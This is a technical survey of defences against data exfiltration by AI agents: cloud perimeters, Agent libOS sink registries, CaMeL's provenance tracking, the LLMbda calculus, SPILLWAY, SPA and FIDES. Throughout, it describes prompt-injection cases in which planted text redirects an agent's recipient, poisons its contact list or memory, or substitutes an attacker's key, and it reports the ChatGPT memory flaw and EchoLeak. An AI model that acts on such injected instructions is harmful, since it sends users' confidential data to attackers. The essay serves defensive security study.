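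Requests without the header are not restricted, so the rule doesn't cover devices outside the firm's network, as Anthropic warns in its instructions for government customers. The proxy must also delete any header of the same name before adding its own, or a program inside the network could supply a list that includes the attacker's tenant. Ordinary traffic still works if the proxy doesn't delete the old header, so nobody may notice the mistake. Anthropic suggests a test in which the client sends a header permitting its own tenant while the proxy's list excludes that tenant. If Anthropic's servers accept the request, the client has overridden the firm's rule.

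### Cloud data perimeters

Storage services have the same problem on a larger scale. AWS customers keep files in S3, in containers called buckets. A firm whose own programs use S3 cannot block it, and the security company Tracebit points out that an attacker inside the firm's network could use their own credentials to write to their own bucket. AWS's answer is a data perimeter, which its *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* defines as a set of rules that let only trusted identities reach trusted resources from expected networks. AWS records which organisation owns each bucket and each credential, so the firm can write a rule that requires both to be its own.

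If the firm attaches the rule to its own identities, it can stop an agent from using the firm's credentials to write to a stranger's bucket, but not from using a stranger's credentials, because those belong to another organisation. To stop that as well, the firm can send its traffic through a VPC endpoint, a private connection between its cloud network and S3, and attach the rule there. The endpoint applies the rule to every request that passes through it, whoever owns the credentials. AWS's *Preventing data exfiltration in a private VPC* recommends such an endpoint to keep users from copying files into their own buckets.

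Google Cloud does something similar with a header that a firm's proxy adds to requests from devices the firm manages. The header can let employees read files from any organisation's storage while limiting their other access to the firm's own. This distinction is useful for an agent, which may need public data sets but rarely has reason to write to somebody else's storage.

A perimeter requires more of the provider than the other remedies do, because the provider has to know who owns every resource and check that ownership on every request, across all its services. AWS warns that some of its rules can give unintended results with services that do not yet support them.

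Firms also have legitimate reasons to cross the perimeter. Some software packages come from buckets that AWS owns, so a firm that needs them has to write exceptions. An endpoint handles only requests to its own region, so requests to buckets in other regions bypass it unless the firm blocks or redirects them. An employee can save a file to a laptop at work and upload it later over public Wi-Fi. Tracebit found that AWS's records of refused requests could also carry data to an outsider, a gap that AWS closed in September 2024.

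Ownership checks also fail when a resource inside the firm forwards data to one outside. For example, somebody may have set a stream of logs that the firm owns to send copies to another company's account. The check passes because the firm owns the stream, so AWS advises blocking such settings or restricting who may change them.

AWS calls these controls coarse-grained and says firms still need finer permissions within them. A perimeter that allows all the firm's buckets would let the assistant copy the payroll file into one that every employee can read. Preventing that requires a separate entry and ceiling for each bucket.

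## Agent libOS: a registry with trust levels and sensitivity ceilings

An AWS perimeter can establish who owns a bucket, but it doesn't record how sensitive a file is or the most sensitive data each bucket should hold. A registry records both and compares them whenever data is about to leave. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) gives the fullest published design for such a registry.

Zhang, of Tsinghua University, built Agent libOS for agents that change after installation. Such an agent can load new instructions, write its own tools, start child processes (further agents that share the work) and save its state for later. Each of these changes adds to what the model can request. If the runtime allowed the model to use every tool on its list, an agent could gain a new way to send data out just by writing a tool. Agent libOS therefore leaves the registry to the host, meaning the ordinary program that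 sets up the runtime and the people who operate it. Tools that the agent writes have to pass the same checks as tools that the firm installed.

### What each entry records

| Field | What it records | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical identity | The one official name of the destination | The model passing off an unapproved destination as an approved one |
| Trust level | How far the firm relies on the sink | Sensitive data going to a half-trusted sink without a person's decision |
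| Maximum sensitivity | The ceiling, c(s) | Payroll data going to a sink that the firm approved for invoices |
| Tenant allowlist | The organisations whose data the sink may receive | One client's papers going to another client |
| Principal allowlist | The people or accounts whose data the sink may receive | One employee's private files going to a service meant for another |
| Provider identity hash | A fingerprint of the service behind the name | Somebody replacing the service while the name stays the same |
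| Generation number | A count that rises with every change | The runtime acting on an approval that predates the change |

The host, not the model, determines a sink's identity. To use an outside service, the agent gives the short name the host registered for that service and the details of the request. The host has already set the web address and the credential, so the agent cannot substitute a stranger's API key the way Claude did in Rehberger's attack.

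The tenant list blocks the planted request for another client's contract, which passes the flow rule when both clients have the same ceiling. In Agent libOS, a label records whose data it is as well as how sensitive it is. The contract's label identifies the client it belongs to, and the receiving mailbox accepts only its own client's data, so the runtime refuses the message.

A hash is a short string computed from some data, and it changes if the data changes. The provider hash lets the runtime detect changes to the service's registered details since the firm approved the service. It probably would not have caught Salesforce's lapsed domain, because the new owner did not alter Salesforce's records. The entry also lacks an expiry date and a named owner.

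The generation number guards against changes to the registry between an approval and the transfer. Say the manager approves a transfer to an outside adviser at ten o'clock, and a colleague lowers the adviser's ceiling at five past. The approval refers to the old generation, so the runtime will not use it. If the number covers the whole registry, as Zhang's term "Sink-registry generation" suggests, an unrelated edit also cancels pending approvals. This is a nuisance in a firm that edits its registry often, but at worst somebody has to approve the same transfer twice.

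A separate trust level lets a firm require human review for a sink without lowering its ceiling. Suppose the office manager's firm sends payroll figures to a payroll company every month and to a pensions adviser about once a year. Both need restricted data, so both need a ceiling of 3. The firm is content for the assistant to deal with the payroll company unattended, but wants a person to check anything that goes to the adviser. If the registry had only ceilings, the firm would have to give the adviser a 3 and lose that check, or give it a lower number and block the yearly letter. Because trust is set separately, the firm can mark the adviser as conditional and keep its ceiling at 3, so that highly sensitive data goes there only when a person releases it.

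The trust level and the sensitivity ceiling also change for different reasons. If the payroll company reports a break-in, the firm can lower the company's trust level and have someone check every transfer. The ceiling still records what the company needs for its work, so nobody has to reconstruct it after the break-in is resolved.

### The condition for sending

Before data leaves, the runtime evaluates a condition that Zhang calls FlowAdmit:

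FlowAdmit(p, r, x, s) ≡ [sources(x) = V] ∧ [labels(V) = ℓ] ∧ [clear(s, ℓ) ∨ consume(release(p, x, s, V, ℓ))] ∧ [integrity(ℓ) ≥ minIntegrity(r)]

Here p is the agent's process, r its request, x the data and s the sink, while ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". In words, the runtime must know exactly which sources the data came from and how they are labelled. The sink must be cleared for data with those labels, or a person must have released this data to it. The data must also be reliable enough for the operation.

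V is the set of sources that went into x, each in a particular version, and ℓ is their combined label. The host works out both, so the model can't change a payroll summary's label by describing it as a public notice. The payroll file is still among the summary's sources. Versions matter because a file can change after the runtime has checked it. If a colleague pastes salaries into a draft after the check, the new version no longer matches V.

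The term clear(s, ℓ) is the flow rule, L(x) ≤ c(s), with the trust level and the two allowlists added. The formula and Zhang's prose differ on what a release can do when that test fails. Read literally, the "or" in the formula lets a release replace clearance, so a person could release the payroll file to any address. In the prose, a release is an extra requirement for sending highly sensitive data to a sink that the registry already allows to receive it on that condition. The two agree if "clear" means cleared without conditions and the runtime accepts releases only for conditional sinks. This reading is also safer, because if a planted instruction led a manager to approve a transfer, the data could go only to a sink that somebody had already rated.

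The last term is an integrity floor, which belongs to the operation rather than the sink. Suppose the assistant can update the bank details that the firm's bank holds for each supplier. The firm sets the floor for this operation at 3, which only text from the manager herself meets. A supplier's email giving a new account number has integrity 1, so the runtime refuses the update, even though the number is hardly secret and the bank has the highest trust level and ceiling in the registry. A release would not change this, because a person who releases data decides only that the sink may see it, not that the data is genuine.

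The floor has to be low for everyday messages. A reply to a supplier draws on the supplier's email, so the reply's integrity is at most 1, and a floor of 2 would block it. The floor therefore protects a few consequential operations well but does little to protect ordinary correspondence.

### One release for one transfer

A release is a form of declassification, and Zhang limits each one to a single agent process, a single sink and one exact piece of data. It also depends on the versions of the data's sources, their labels, the limits set for the agent's current task and the registry's generation number. If any of these changes before the data leaves, the release no longer works. An agent therefore cannot get approval for a harmless draft, add a paragraph and send it under the same release.

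Before it contacts the outside service, the runtime reserves the release and records what it is about to do. Sending the data uses up the release. If the runtime can establish that nothing was sent, it can restore the reservation. If a crash occurs just after the request has left, the data may or may not have arrived, so Agent libOS marks the outcome as unknown. It does not retry, as many programs would, because a retry could deliver the payroll file twice on a single approval. The case then waits for attention unless the service can confirm what it received. Zhang simulated crashes at six points in this process, using a separate ledger to count what reached the service, and the runtime passed at all six.

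The release is safe to grant because the payroll file's label stays at 3 after the release is used. If approving the letter to the pensions adviser had lowered the label to 0, the assistant could have sent the same figures to the supplier in its next message. The runtime's log keeps a record of the release, but a log entry does not count as permission for anything. The agent also cannot remove a label by passing the figures to a child process, because messages between processes keep their labels and the receiving process must be allowed to take data of that kind.

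Agent libOS does little about label creep, because it combines labels conservatively and doesn't check whether a sentence really depends on a file the model has read. A firm can reduce the problem by doing payroll work in a separate process, since each process has its own memory. It should also keep the number of conditional sinks small, because a manager who has to release twenty messages a day will probably stop reading them, and requiring a release would then no longer protect the data.

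### Permission to use the tool

FlowAdmit determines whether data may reach a sink. Agent libOS applies a second condition, OpAdmit, to the operation itself. The agent's process must be running, and it must hold a capability, a permission for a particular type of operation on a particular resource. The operation must stay within the agent's budget and the limits the host has set for the task. A fixed rule or a person must approve it. The call must also go through the runtime's function for that type of operation, so no tool can avoid the checks by reaching the resource another way.

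The assistant must have permission to send, and the recipient must be cleared for the data. An assistant with permission to email the supplier still cannot send it the payroll file, because the supplier is not cleared for that file. The payroll company may be cleared for it, but the assistant still needs permission to send email.

The manager may therefore get two easily confused questions about a single email: whether the assistant may message the adviser at all, and whether it may send the adviser this payroll summary. Approving the first does not approve the second, so a product that merged them into one "Allow?" button would lose the distinction that Zhang's two conditions are meant to preserve.

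### A payroll summary and three destinations

The office manager asks her assistant to combine the payroll file with the firm's public holiday calendar, which a colleague wrote, and send a summary. The payroll file has sensitivity 3 and integrity 3. The calendar has sensitivity 0 and integrity 2. The summary therefore has sensitivity max(3, 0) = 3 and integrity min(3, 2) = 2. The integrity floor for sending email is 1.

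The model has to read the payroll file to write the summary, and it runs on another company's servers. Agent libOS treats the model provider like any other sink. If the provider's ceiling were below 3, the runtime would refuse to send it the file, and the model couldn't write the summary. This example assumes the ceiling is 3.

The assistant then tries to send the summary to three recipients: the payroll company, which is trusted and has a ceiling of 3; the pensions adviser, which is conditional and has the same ceiling; and an address not in the registry. Agent libOS lets an unlisted sink receive data rated "normal". The firm counts level 1 (internal) as normal and anything above it as highly sensitive.

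| Data offered | Payroll company | Pensions adviser | Unlisted address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday calendar alone (0) | Admits | Admits | Admits |
| Summary (3) | Admits | Admits only with a release | Refuses |
| Summary, if the payroll file was wrongly labelled 1 | Admits | Admits | Admits |

A release does not allow the summary to go to the unlisted address, at least on the stricter reading of the rule. If the manager wants to send it there, somebody has to add the address to the registry first and set its trust level and ceiling. This takes longer than clicking a button, and the person who does it is more likely to look up whose address it is.

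If the manager had asked for a summary of both the payroll file and a web page, its integrity would have been min(3, 0) = 0, below the floor of 1. The runtime would have refused all three destinations, including the payroll company, and nobody could have released the summary.

### Destinations nobody has rated

As the last row of the table shows, an unlisted sink has the lowest trust level but may still receive "normal" data. This is a weakness in the default, because it makes the registry looser than an allowlist. A payroll file mislabelled as "normal" can reach any destination that the agent has permission to contact, whereas an allowlist would restrict it to the listed sinks.

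Mislabelling is an ordinary mistake. Someone exports the payroll to a spreadsheet, or pastes three salaries into a budget note, and the new file gets the system's default label. If that label is "normal", forgetting to classify a document has the same effect as approving it for unknown recipients. Agent libOS can also run a classifier that examines the content of a request. Its findings can count against an action but never permit one. The classifier is off by default and does not correct labels, so a payroll file it flagged would still be labelled "normal" afterwards.

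Zhang's other condition limits the damage. The host must set up all outside services, Git remotes and model providers in advance, so the agent cannot enter a web address of its own choosing. The lax default therefore matters most for services that the firm has connected but not rated. There are likely to be many of these, since people need to connect a service to do their work, while rating it is an extra task. A firm that often leaves services unrated would do better to set the default for unlisted sinks to 0, or to refuse them altogether, and accept the complaints.

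Trusted Extensions, a part of the Solaris operating system for networks that handle labelled data, has a similar table and a similar default. According to Oracle's *Network Security Attributes in Trusted Extensions* (2017), an entry for a remote computer can give a minimum and a maximum label, and a packet may go to that computer only if the packet's label lies between them. The maximum corresponds to c(s). A computer that does not support labels gets a single default label, which reflects how far the administrator trusts it and largely determines what it may receive, so this one setting combines the two that Zhang separates. The software looks first for an entry with the computer's exact address and then for the narrowest range of addresses that contains it, according to Oracle's *Trusted Network Fallback Mechanism* (2020). Oracle's *Limiting the Hosts That Can Reach the Trusted Network*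 (2017) explains that the installation includes a catch-all entry, which gives the lowest label to every computer not otherwise listed. Oracle warns that this entry can be a security risk and advises administrators to list specific computers instead. A computer with no entry cannot communicate with the system, so removing the catch-all turns the table into an allowlist.

### What the tests measured

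Zhang tested the runtime on 33 scripted tasks. Each task has a set of files, a fixed sequence of actions, a list of allowed and forbidden effects, and a final check of what happened. The tasks cover files, shell commands, Git, outside services, child processes and data flows. In some, the agent tries to widen its own powers by loading a tool or restoring an old saved state. Zhang also ran the same scripts on three simpler set-ups and on three versions of Agent libOS, each with one protection removed.

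| Set-up | Safe tasks | Unauthorised effects | Permitted actions wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools called directly | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
| Tools with a confirmation step | 13 of 33 | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 |
| Tools blocked by category | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 |
| Agent libOS, complete | 33 of 33 | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 |
| Without approval at the runtime's own functions | 33 of 33 | 0 of 118 | 0 of 118 |
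| Without separate memory areas | 31 of 33 | 2 of 121 | 0 of 119 |
| Without limits on what a copied process inherits | 32 of 33 | 1 of 120 | 0 of 119 |

The complete runtime prevented every forbidden effect and refused nothing it should have allowed. Among the simpler set-ups, the one with a confirmation step had as many unauthorised effects as the one where the agent called tools directly, with 20 in each. Their share of the total was 31% with confirmation and 69% without it because the total counts only effects that definitely took place, and more of the permitted ones did so with confirmation. Zhang deliberately left the runtime's protections out of these set-ups and does not present them as a fair picture of competing products.

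No version of the test removes the flow check, FlowAdmit, and this gap matters for a registry. The three partial versions leave out approval, memory separation or inheritance limits. FlowAdmit may have stopped many forbidden effects that nothing else would have caught, or very few. Removing the approval step caused no unauthorised effects, so at least one protection was redundant in this set of tasks. Rerunning the 33 scripts with FlowAdmit always returning "yes" would show how many forbidden effects it alone prevents, and would take little work.

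A script is a reasonable way to test a runtime meant to refuse bad requests whatever the model intends, because a real model might not make the request, and then the check would never run. But a script contains only the requests its author thought of, and here the same person designed the runtime and the tests. In an earlier version of the evaluation, with 27 tasks, the runtime wrongly refused 7% of permitted actions. That figure is now zero, partly because both the system and the tasks were revised, so a firm that tried Agent libOS on its own workflows should expect some unwanted refusals.

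Zhang also ran a real model through four kinds of work, three times each. The agent maintained a code repository, handled a refund on a customer website, compared conflicting research sources and analysed some data. The website and the research sources contained planted instructions, and in some tasks the runtime restarted midway. All 12 runs were safe and completed the task. The tasks were not a random sample of office work, and even if they had been, 12 runs without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 22%. The runs also provide little evidence about the registry, because the browser tool could not open arbitrary web addresses. An instruction to send data to a stranger's site would have failed before FlowAdmit checked it.

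Three scenarios come closest to the office manager's situation. In them, the runtime made changes to simulated mail, customer records and a calendar, and it passed all three. Another 80 scenarios checked the design against a model of the services without carrying out the actions, and all of them passed. These results are good evidence that the software does what Zhang's formulas require in the cases tried, but how often it would prevent a leak in a working firm is still unknown.

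### Beyond the runtime's reach

Zhang says that Agent libOS is not designed to control how a recipient handles, forwards or stores data after receiving it. The runtime would therefore miss the second step of a leak like EchoLeak. A registry entry has no field for where a sink can forward data, so whoever sets the sink's sensitivity ceiling has to account for those destinations by hand.

Some recipients are programs on the firm's own machine. A connector that links the agent to an outside tool through MCP may run as an ordinary program under the host's account. The runtime checks what it hands to the connector, but the connector can then open network connections that the runtime does not monitor. The same is true of any shell command the agent has permission to run. Zhang recommends running such programs in containers or small virtual machines. The firm would then want an ordinary network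 allowlist around each container, so the registry supplements that older control.

The agent can also choose the wrong sink among those that pass. Suppose the accountant and the payroll company are both trusted with restricted data, and a supplier's email contains an instruction to send the payroll file to the accountant. The file's sensitivity is within the accountant's ceiling, and the firm is on the accountant's list of tenants. If the assistant attaches the original file, it also clears any integrity floor, because the manager wrote it and its integrity is therefore 3. FlowAdmit has no term for who chose the recipient. Zhang accepts that untrusted text can still lead an agent to take a harmful action that its permissions allow.

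## CaMeL: tracing who supplied the recipient's name

The language model fills in the "to" field of an email tool and the address field of a web tool, so anyone who can influence the model can influence who receives the data. Agent libOS does not check who picked the recipient.

For these fields, the runtime should let a tool argument select a destination but never accept the argument as proof that the destination is trusted. An address in the "to" field is only a request to send data there. If the model adds that the address belongs to the firm's new auditor, the runtime should ignore that claim, because the model may have copied both the claim and the address from the same email.

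A system can apply the rule by making the model choose from registered identifiers, as Zhang does for outside services. An attacker may still steer the model to the wrong entry, and the list leaves out customers writing for the first time and most websites an agent finds while browsing.

The runtime can also trace where an address came from and refuse it if the source was untrusted. This works for addresses nobody has registered, provided the runtime knows who could have written each source. The last option is to ask the user, who may know things no program has recorded but has limited patience for questions. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, traces addresses and asks the user about any that fail the check.

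### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", builds on a design with two language models that Willison proposed in 2023 (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). In that design, a privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never reads emails, files or web pages. A quarantined model reads them and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the results only by name, as in "display summary 1 to the user", so instructions planted in an email reach only the quarantined model, which cannot act on them.

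Debenedetti's team found a gap in this design. Suppose the plan is to find Bob's address in the meeting notes and send him a document. An attacker who has edited the notes cannot add a step to the plan, but can get the quarantined model to return a different address. The assistant then follows the plan but sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL closes the gap by having the privileged model write its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and keeps two records with every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these as the value's sources (where it came from) and its readers (who may see it). An address extracted from an email has that email among its sources. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call based on the tool,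 its arguments and their records.

The split also reduces what the model provider receives, since the privileged model receives the manager's request but not the files. Willison points out that the quarantined model's task is easier, so a smaller model running on the user's own machine could do it. The outside provider's ceiling would then only need to be high enough for the manager's requests.

### Sending the notes to Bob

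Suppose the office manager types "send the notes to Bob". If Bob is in her contacts, the privileged model might write this program:

```
notes   = find_file("meeting notes")
address = look_up_contact("Bob")
send_email(to=address, attachment=notes)
```

CaMeL requires an email's recipient to be trusted. Here the name "Bob" came from the manager and the address came from her contacts. If the firm's policy treats the contact list as a trusted source, the address passes. The interpreter can also check whether the recipient is permitted to read the notes, a check that Microsoft's FIDES system develops further. If Bob already has access to them, the message is sent without asking for confirmation.

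Now suppose Bob is not in her contacts, and she says that his address is in a planning document that several outside firms can edit. The second line of the program changes:

```
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", planning_document)
```

The interpreter can require the answer to be formatted as an email address, which keeps out stray instructions, but an attacker's address would also pass that check. The sources of the address now include a document that outsiders can edit, so the address fails the policy and CaMeL prompts the manager for approval before sending the message.

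| Address used | Sources include | Bob may read the notes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's, from the contacts | Contact list | Yes | Sends |
| Bob's, from the contacts | Contact list | No | Asks the manager |
| Bob's, from the document | Shared document | Yes | Asks the manager |
| An attacker's, from the document | Shared document | Yes | Asks the manager |

The last two rows have the same result because the interpreter checks where the address came from, not the address itself. It can't determine whether the document is trustworthy, so it interrupts the manager in both cases.

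CaMeL judges the recipient separately from the rest of the message, whereas Zhang's integrity floor covers the whole message and so has to stay low to allow ordinary replies. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) generalizes CaMeL's approach by giving each argument of a tool call its own requirement. The firm could then require integrity 2 for the "to" field and 0 for the body, which would let the assistant quote the supplier freely without letting the supplier choose the recipient.

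CaMeL applies its policies at each tool call, so a long task may fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check that examines the whole program before any tool runs. If the program would send a message to an address from an untrusted source, the checker returns the offending sequence of steps and the privileged model tries again, perhaps by looking Bob up in the contacts. This check can fully reproduce 22 of the 28 trust rules that CaMeL uses in a standard benchmark. Others depend on facts known only when the program runs, such as who has access to a file.

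### Results on AgentDojo

That benchmark, AgentDojo, has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: office work, Slack, travel and banking. It plants attack text in what the tools return, then checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a proposal for adapting the system to businesses, puts CaMeL's completion rate at 67%. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, report that two injections succeeded in the original evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a document, a case Debenedetti's team considered outside the system's scope. The other was an artefact of the scoring, which counted a verbatim quotation from a hotel review as a successful attack.

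Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks in 2026 with two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5. They ran each of the 16 tasks three times with the policies off and three times with them on. Some of the attacked runs did not finish, and the last column of the table counts only those that did.

| Policies | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
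| Off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The policies roughly halved the number of completed tasks. In a separate run by Nikolaou and colleagues with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL completed the same 37.5% of banking tasks (6 of 16), and 49 of the 97 tasks overall. The drop from 67% may partly reflect differences in the models and set-up, but it is hard to dispute that the policies reduced the number of banking tasks completed.

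The policies' benefit is harder to see, since only five of 622 attacks succeeded without them. Separating the two models had already stopped most of the rest. Garby and colleagues paired each banking task with nine attacks, and in 97 of the 144 pairs the attack needed a tool that the user's task would never call for. I think the benchmark also understates the policies' benefit, because its planted text is mostly instructions, which a good model often ignores when its job is to extract one value. An attacker could instead replace Bob's address in a document, which would give the model no instruction to ignore.

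### A formal basis for the policies

CaMeL's protection depends on the interpreter keeping correct records, and Garby and colleagues found cases where it did not. In one, when a program inserted an untrusted value into fixed text, the interpreter treated the result as trusted. If a program built the "to" field this way, an attacker's address could be treated as one the user had supplied.

Another flaw leaks secrets through steps that the program skips. Suppose a program sets a flag to "yes", changes it to "no" if a bank balance is below some threshold, and sends an email only if the flag is still "yes". When the balance is high, the change never runs, so the interpreter never marks the flag as secret. The email goes out, and its arrival reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL has a strict mode for leaks of this general kind, which, according to *PolicySniff* (2026), makes values inherit the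 restrictions of the conditions they depend on. But a record kept during the run covers only the branch that the program takes.

The third flaw was outside the interpreter, in the loop that has the privileged model try again when a program fails. This loop is ordinary Python with no tracking. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. An attacker would struggle to exploit these leaks, since the privileged model does not read the attacker's text. But they undermine the claim that the interpreter is safe whatever program the model writes.

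Garby and colleagues therefore designed a small programming language, the LLMbda calculus, in which every value has a label and every operation combines labels by a stated rule. They proved its main security property with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. To see what they proved, take two runs of an agent that differ only in the untrusted text it reads. A language model's answers are partly random, so each run has a probability distribution over the trusted results it may produce. Call these μ and ν. The theorem states that there is a third distribution ω, with total probability at most 1, such that for every trusted result q:

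μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q).

If both runs always finish, μ and ν each sum to 1, so both equal ω and the untrusted text has no effect on trusted results. If some runs stop early, the statistical distance between μ and ν (half the sum of their absolute differences) is at most the average of the two probabilities of stopping early. For example, if those probabilities are 2% and 4%, the distance is at most 3%.

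Applied to email, the theorem means that if the "to" field has a trusted label, editing an untrusted document can't change the address. At most, it can stop the message from being sent. This is a precise version of the rule that an argument can't establish its own trust.

Some useful tasks need an exception, which the calculus makes through an explicit operation called endorsement. It relabels an untrusted value as trusted. Endorsement is safest when there are few possible values. If an untrusted email can only pick one of n options, its author controls at most log₂ n bits. With eight registered addresses, the author can choose any of them, which is 3 bits of control, but can't add a ninth. A second theorem shows that endorsing a value does not weaken the protection of secrets, so marking an address as trusted cannot make the payroll file public.

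Garby and colleagues built a banking agent called Randori in the new language. The model tests its plan on a made-up bank account until the program works. The program runs on real data only after that, so error messages from real data never influence the plan. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. The comparison somewhat favours Randori, because it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and its model may write endorsements into the plan.

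### When the user points to a document

Endorsements let two attacks through in Randori's 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL failed on the same kind of request in its original evaluation. Such requests are also ordinary for the office manager, who might ask the agent to "send the report to the address in the meeting notes".

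Refusing every such request would be safe but would make the assistant much less useful. Trusting the address because the manager mentioned the notes would be too permissive, since anyone who can edit the notes could then choose where the report goes. She has authorised the assistant to take an address from the document, but she may not have looked at the address, and she hasn't said how sensitive a report can be sent there.

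*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) proposes a system that decides many of these cases without a plan for each task. It relies on tools returning data in separate fields. An email's sender arrives in an address field, while an injected instruction usually arrives in the body. SPILLWAY generally lets the agent send to an address that the user named or that a tool returned in an address field. It refuses an address that appears only in free text, unless the request meets one of a few fixed rules for delegation.

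That refusal would also block the manager's request, so a second language model reviews it. The reviewer checks whether her request implies this recipient and whether she asked for this action and content, and both answers must be yes. SPILLWAY also removes text that looks like planted instructions, keeps a copy, and never sends the reviewer an address from the removed text. In a test without this precaution, the reviewer approved a transfer to the attacker's account when the user had asked the agent to pay a bill.

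With both parts in place, AgentDojo's standard attack never redirected an action to the attacker's target, across three models and all four settings. But the stripping rules target text that resembles an instruction or announces a change of payment details. If an attacker writes the wrong address beside Bob's name in the notes, there may be nothing to strip, and the reviewer may see a plausible recipient for a genuine request. Nor is an address safe for sensitive data just because it comes from an address field. When a stranger emails the firm, the sender field contains the stranger's own address, and it is reasonable to send a reply there but not the payroll file.

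A registry handles the request better because it separates choosing an address from deciding whether to trust it. The notes may supply the address, which the runtime then looks up. If the address belongs to a registered sink whose ceiling is high enough for the report, the message can go. If not, the manager has to decide. She needs more than the question "Send this email?" to judge the request, so the prompt should show her the address, the document it came from and who last edited that line.

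The user will also judge badly if approval prompts come too often. Debenedetti's team lists "user fatigue" among CaMeL's limits, and Willison notes that Troy Hunt, an experienced security researcher, fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. *Operationalizing CaMeL* suggests reserving the heaviest approvals for actions that are irreversible or visible outside the firm, such as external email and bank transfers. That would cut prompts in many jobs, though perhaps not for an assistant that mainly sends email.

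### A poisoned contact list

The trace for "send the notes to Bob" ended at the contact list, which the firm had decided to trust. Suppose that on Monday an attacker sends an email that tricks the assistant into saving the attacker's address as Bob's. On Tuesday the manager asks the assistant to send Bob the notes. The program looks up Bob in the contact list, gets the attacker's address, and treats it as coming from a trusted source.

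*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar case in a real product. A flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app let an instruction planted on a web page write to the app's store of memories about the user. The app drew on those memories in later conversations and kept sending everything the user typed to an attacker's server. According to the paper, untrusted content should never have been able to change a store that the system trusted.

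A system can prevent this by storing each value together with its label. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) does so for agents that remember results from one request to the next. For each request, a model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. A checker follows the labels through the plan and rejects it if untrusted data would reach a tool that needs trusted input. Later plans can refer to saved results by description, such as "the Acme invoice from Monday", but the planning model never sees their contents. When the system retrieves a result, its old label still applies, so the stranger's version of Bob's address would still be untrusted on Tuesday.

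Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, on AgentDojo and on a version of it that splits each task into two to five requests.

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single request | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

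The 0.2% includes two runs that AgentDojo scored as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan. In the single-request test without label checks, all four successful attacks were on the same banking task, which Garby and colleagues describe as reading a file and following its instructions.

SPA's checks interrupt its work much as CaMeL's do, and about half of its single-request runs stopped at the label check. This is partly because SPA judges a tool call by the combined label of all its arguments, so an untrusted sentence in the body of an email counts against the whole message. Girrens and Wang suggest separate requirements for each argument as a possible improvement, which would make SPA more like CaMeL.

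The tests provide little evidence about delayed attacks like the one on Bob's entry. When Girrens and Wang turned off the label checks and let the planning model see stored contents, the attack success rate rose only to 0.6%. They attribute the low rate to the benchmark's attacks, which were not designed to take effect later. The argument for storing labels therefore rests mainly on cases like the ChatGPT flaw.

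Stored labels also don't protect against a wrong address from a trusted source. A colleague may have typed it after a convincing phone call, or Bob may have changed jobs. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) tested 50 cases in which the model took a wrong value from trusted internal material, such as the legal team's address when the user had asked for her manager's. Checking only the source of each value let all 50 through.

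The researchers' own system, IntentFlow, compares the destination with what the user asked for, using a manually maintained directory that links a phrase such as "my manager" to one address. It blocked all 50 attacks and allowed all 50 of the matching legitimate requests. A simplified imitation of CaMeL that accepted only values written out in the request also blocked all 50 attacks, but it refused 16 of the legitimate requests because the user had described the destination instead of spelling it out. The test was easier than office use would be, because the researchers gave IntentFlow a correct statement of what each user wanted. In another test, where IntentFlow often could not work out which web service a request meant, it allowed only 14 of 30 legitimate requests. Asking the user raised that to 28, assuming users always answer correctly.

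IntentFlow's directory is also a contact list, and a wrong entry there would misdirect the message too. The office manager's firm has the same problem if it fills its sink registry by copying everyone's contacts, because a poisoned address would then enter the registry with a ceiling already assigned. Whoever registers Bob should confirm the address with him through another channel, such as a phone number the firm already had. If someone later changes his entry in the contacts, the new address will not match the registry, and the runtime can hold the notes until a person has checked.

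## FIDES and the Microsoft Agent Framework: checking who may read the data

A phone call can confirm that an address is Bob's, but not that Bob may read the notes. CaMeL can check a list of permitted readers before it sends a file. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that relies much more on such lists. FIDES can attach a list to each piece of data an agent reads, and it works out a new list for whatever the model writes from that data.

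### Reader sets and permitted flow

A reader set lists the people or systems allowed to read a piece of data. For an email, FIDES takes the set to be the sender and the recipients. Someone may read a text drawn from two sources only if they may read both, so the new set contains the readers that the two sources have in common. Write S(d) for the reader set of data d. For a text d drawn from x and y:

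S(d) = S(x) ∩ S(y).

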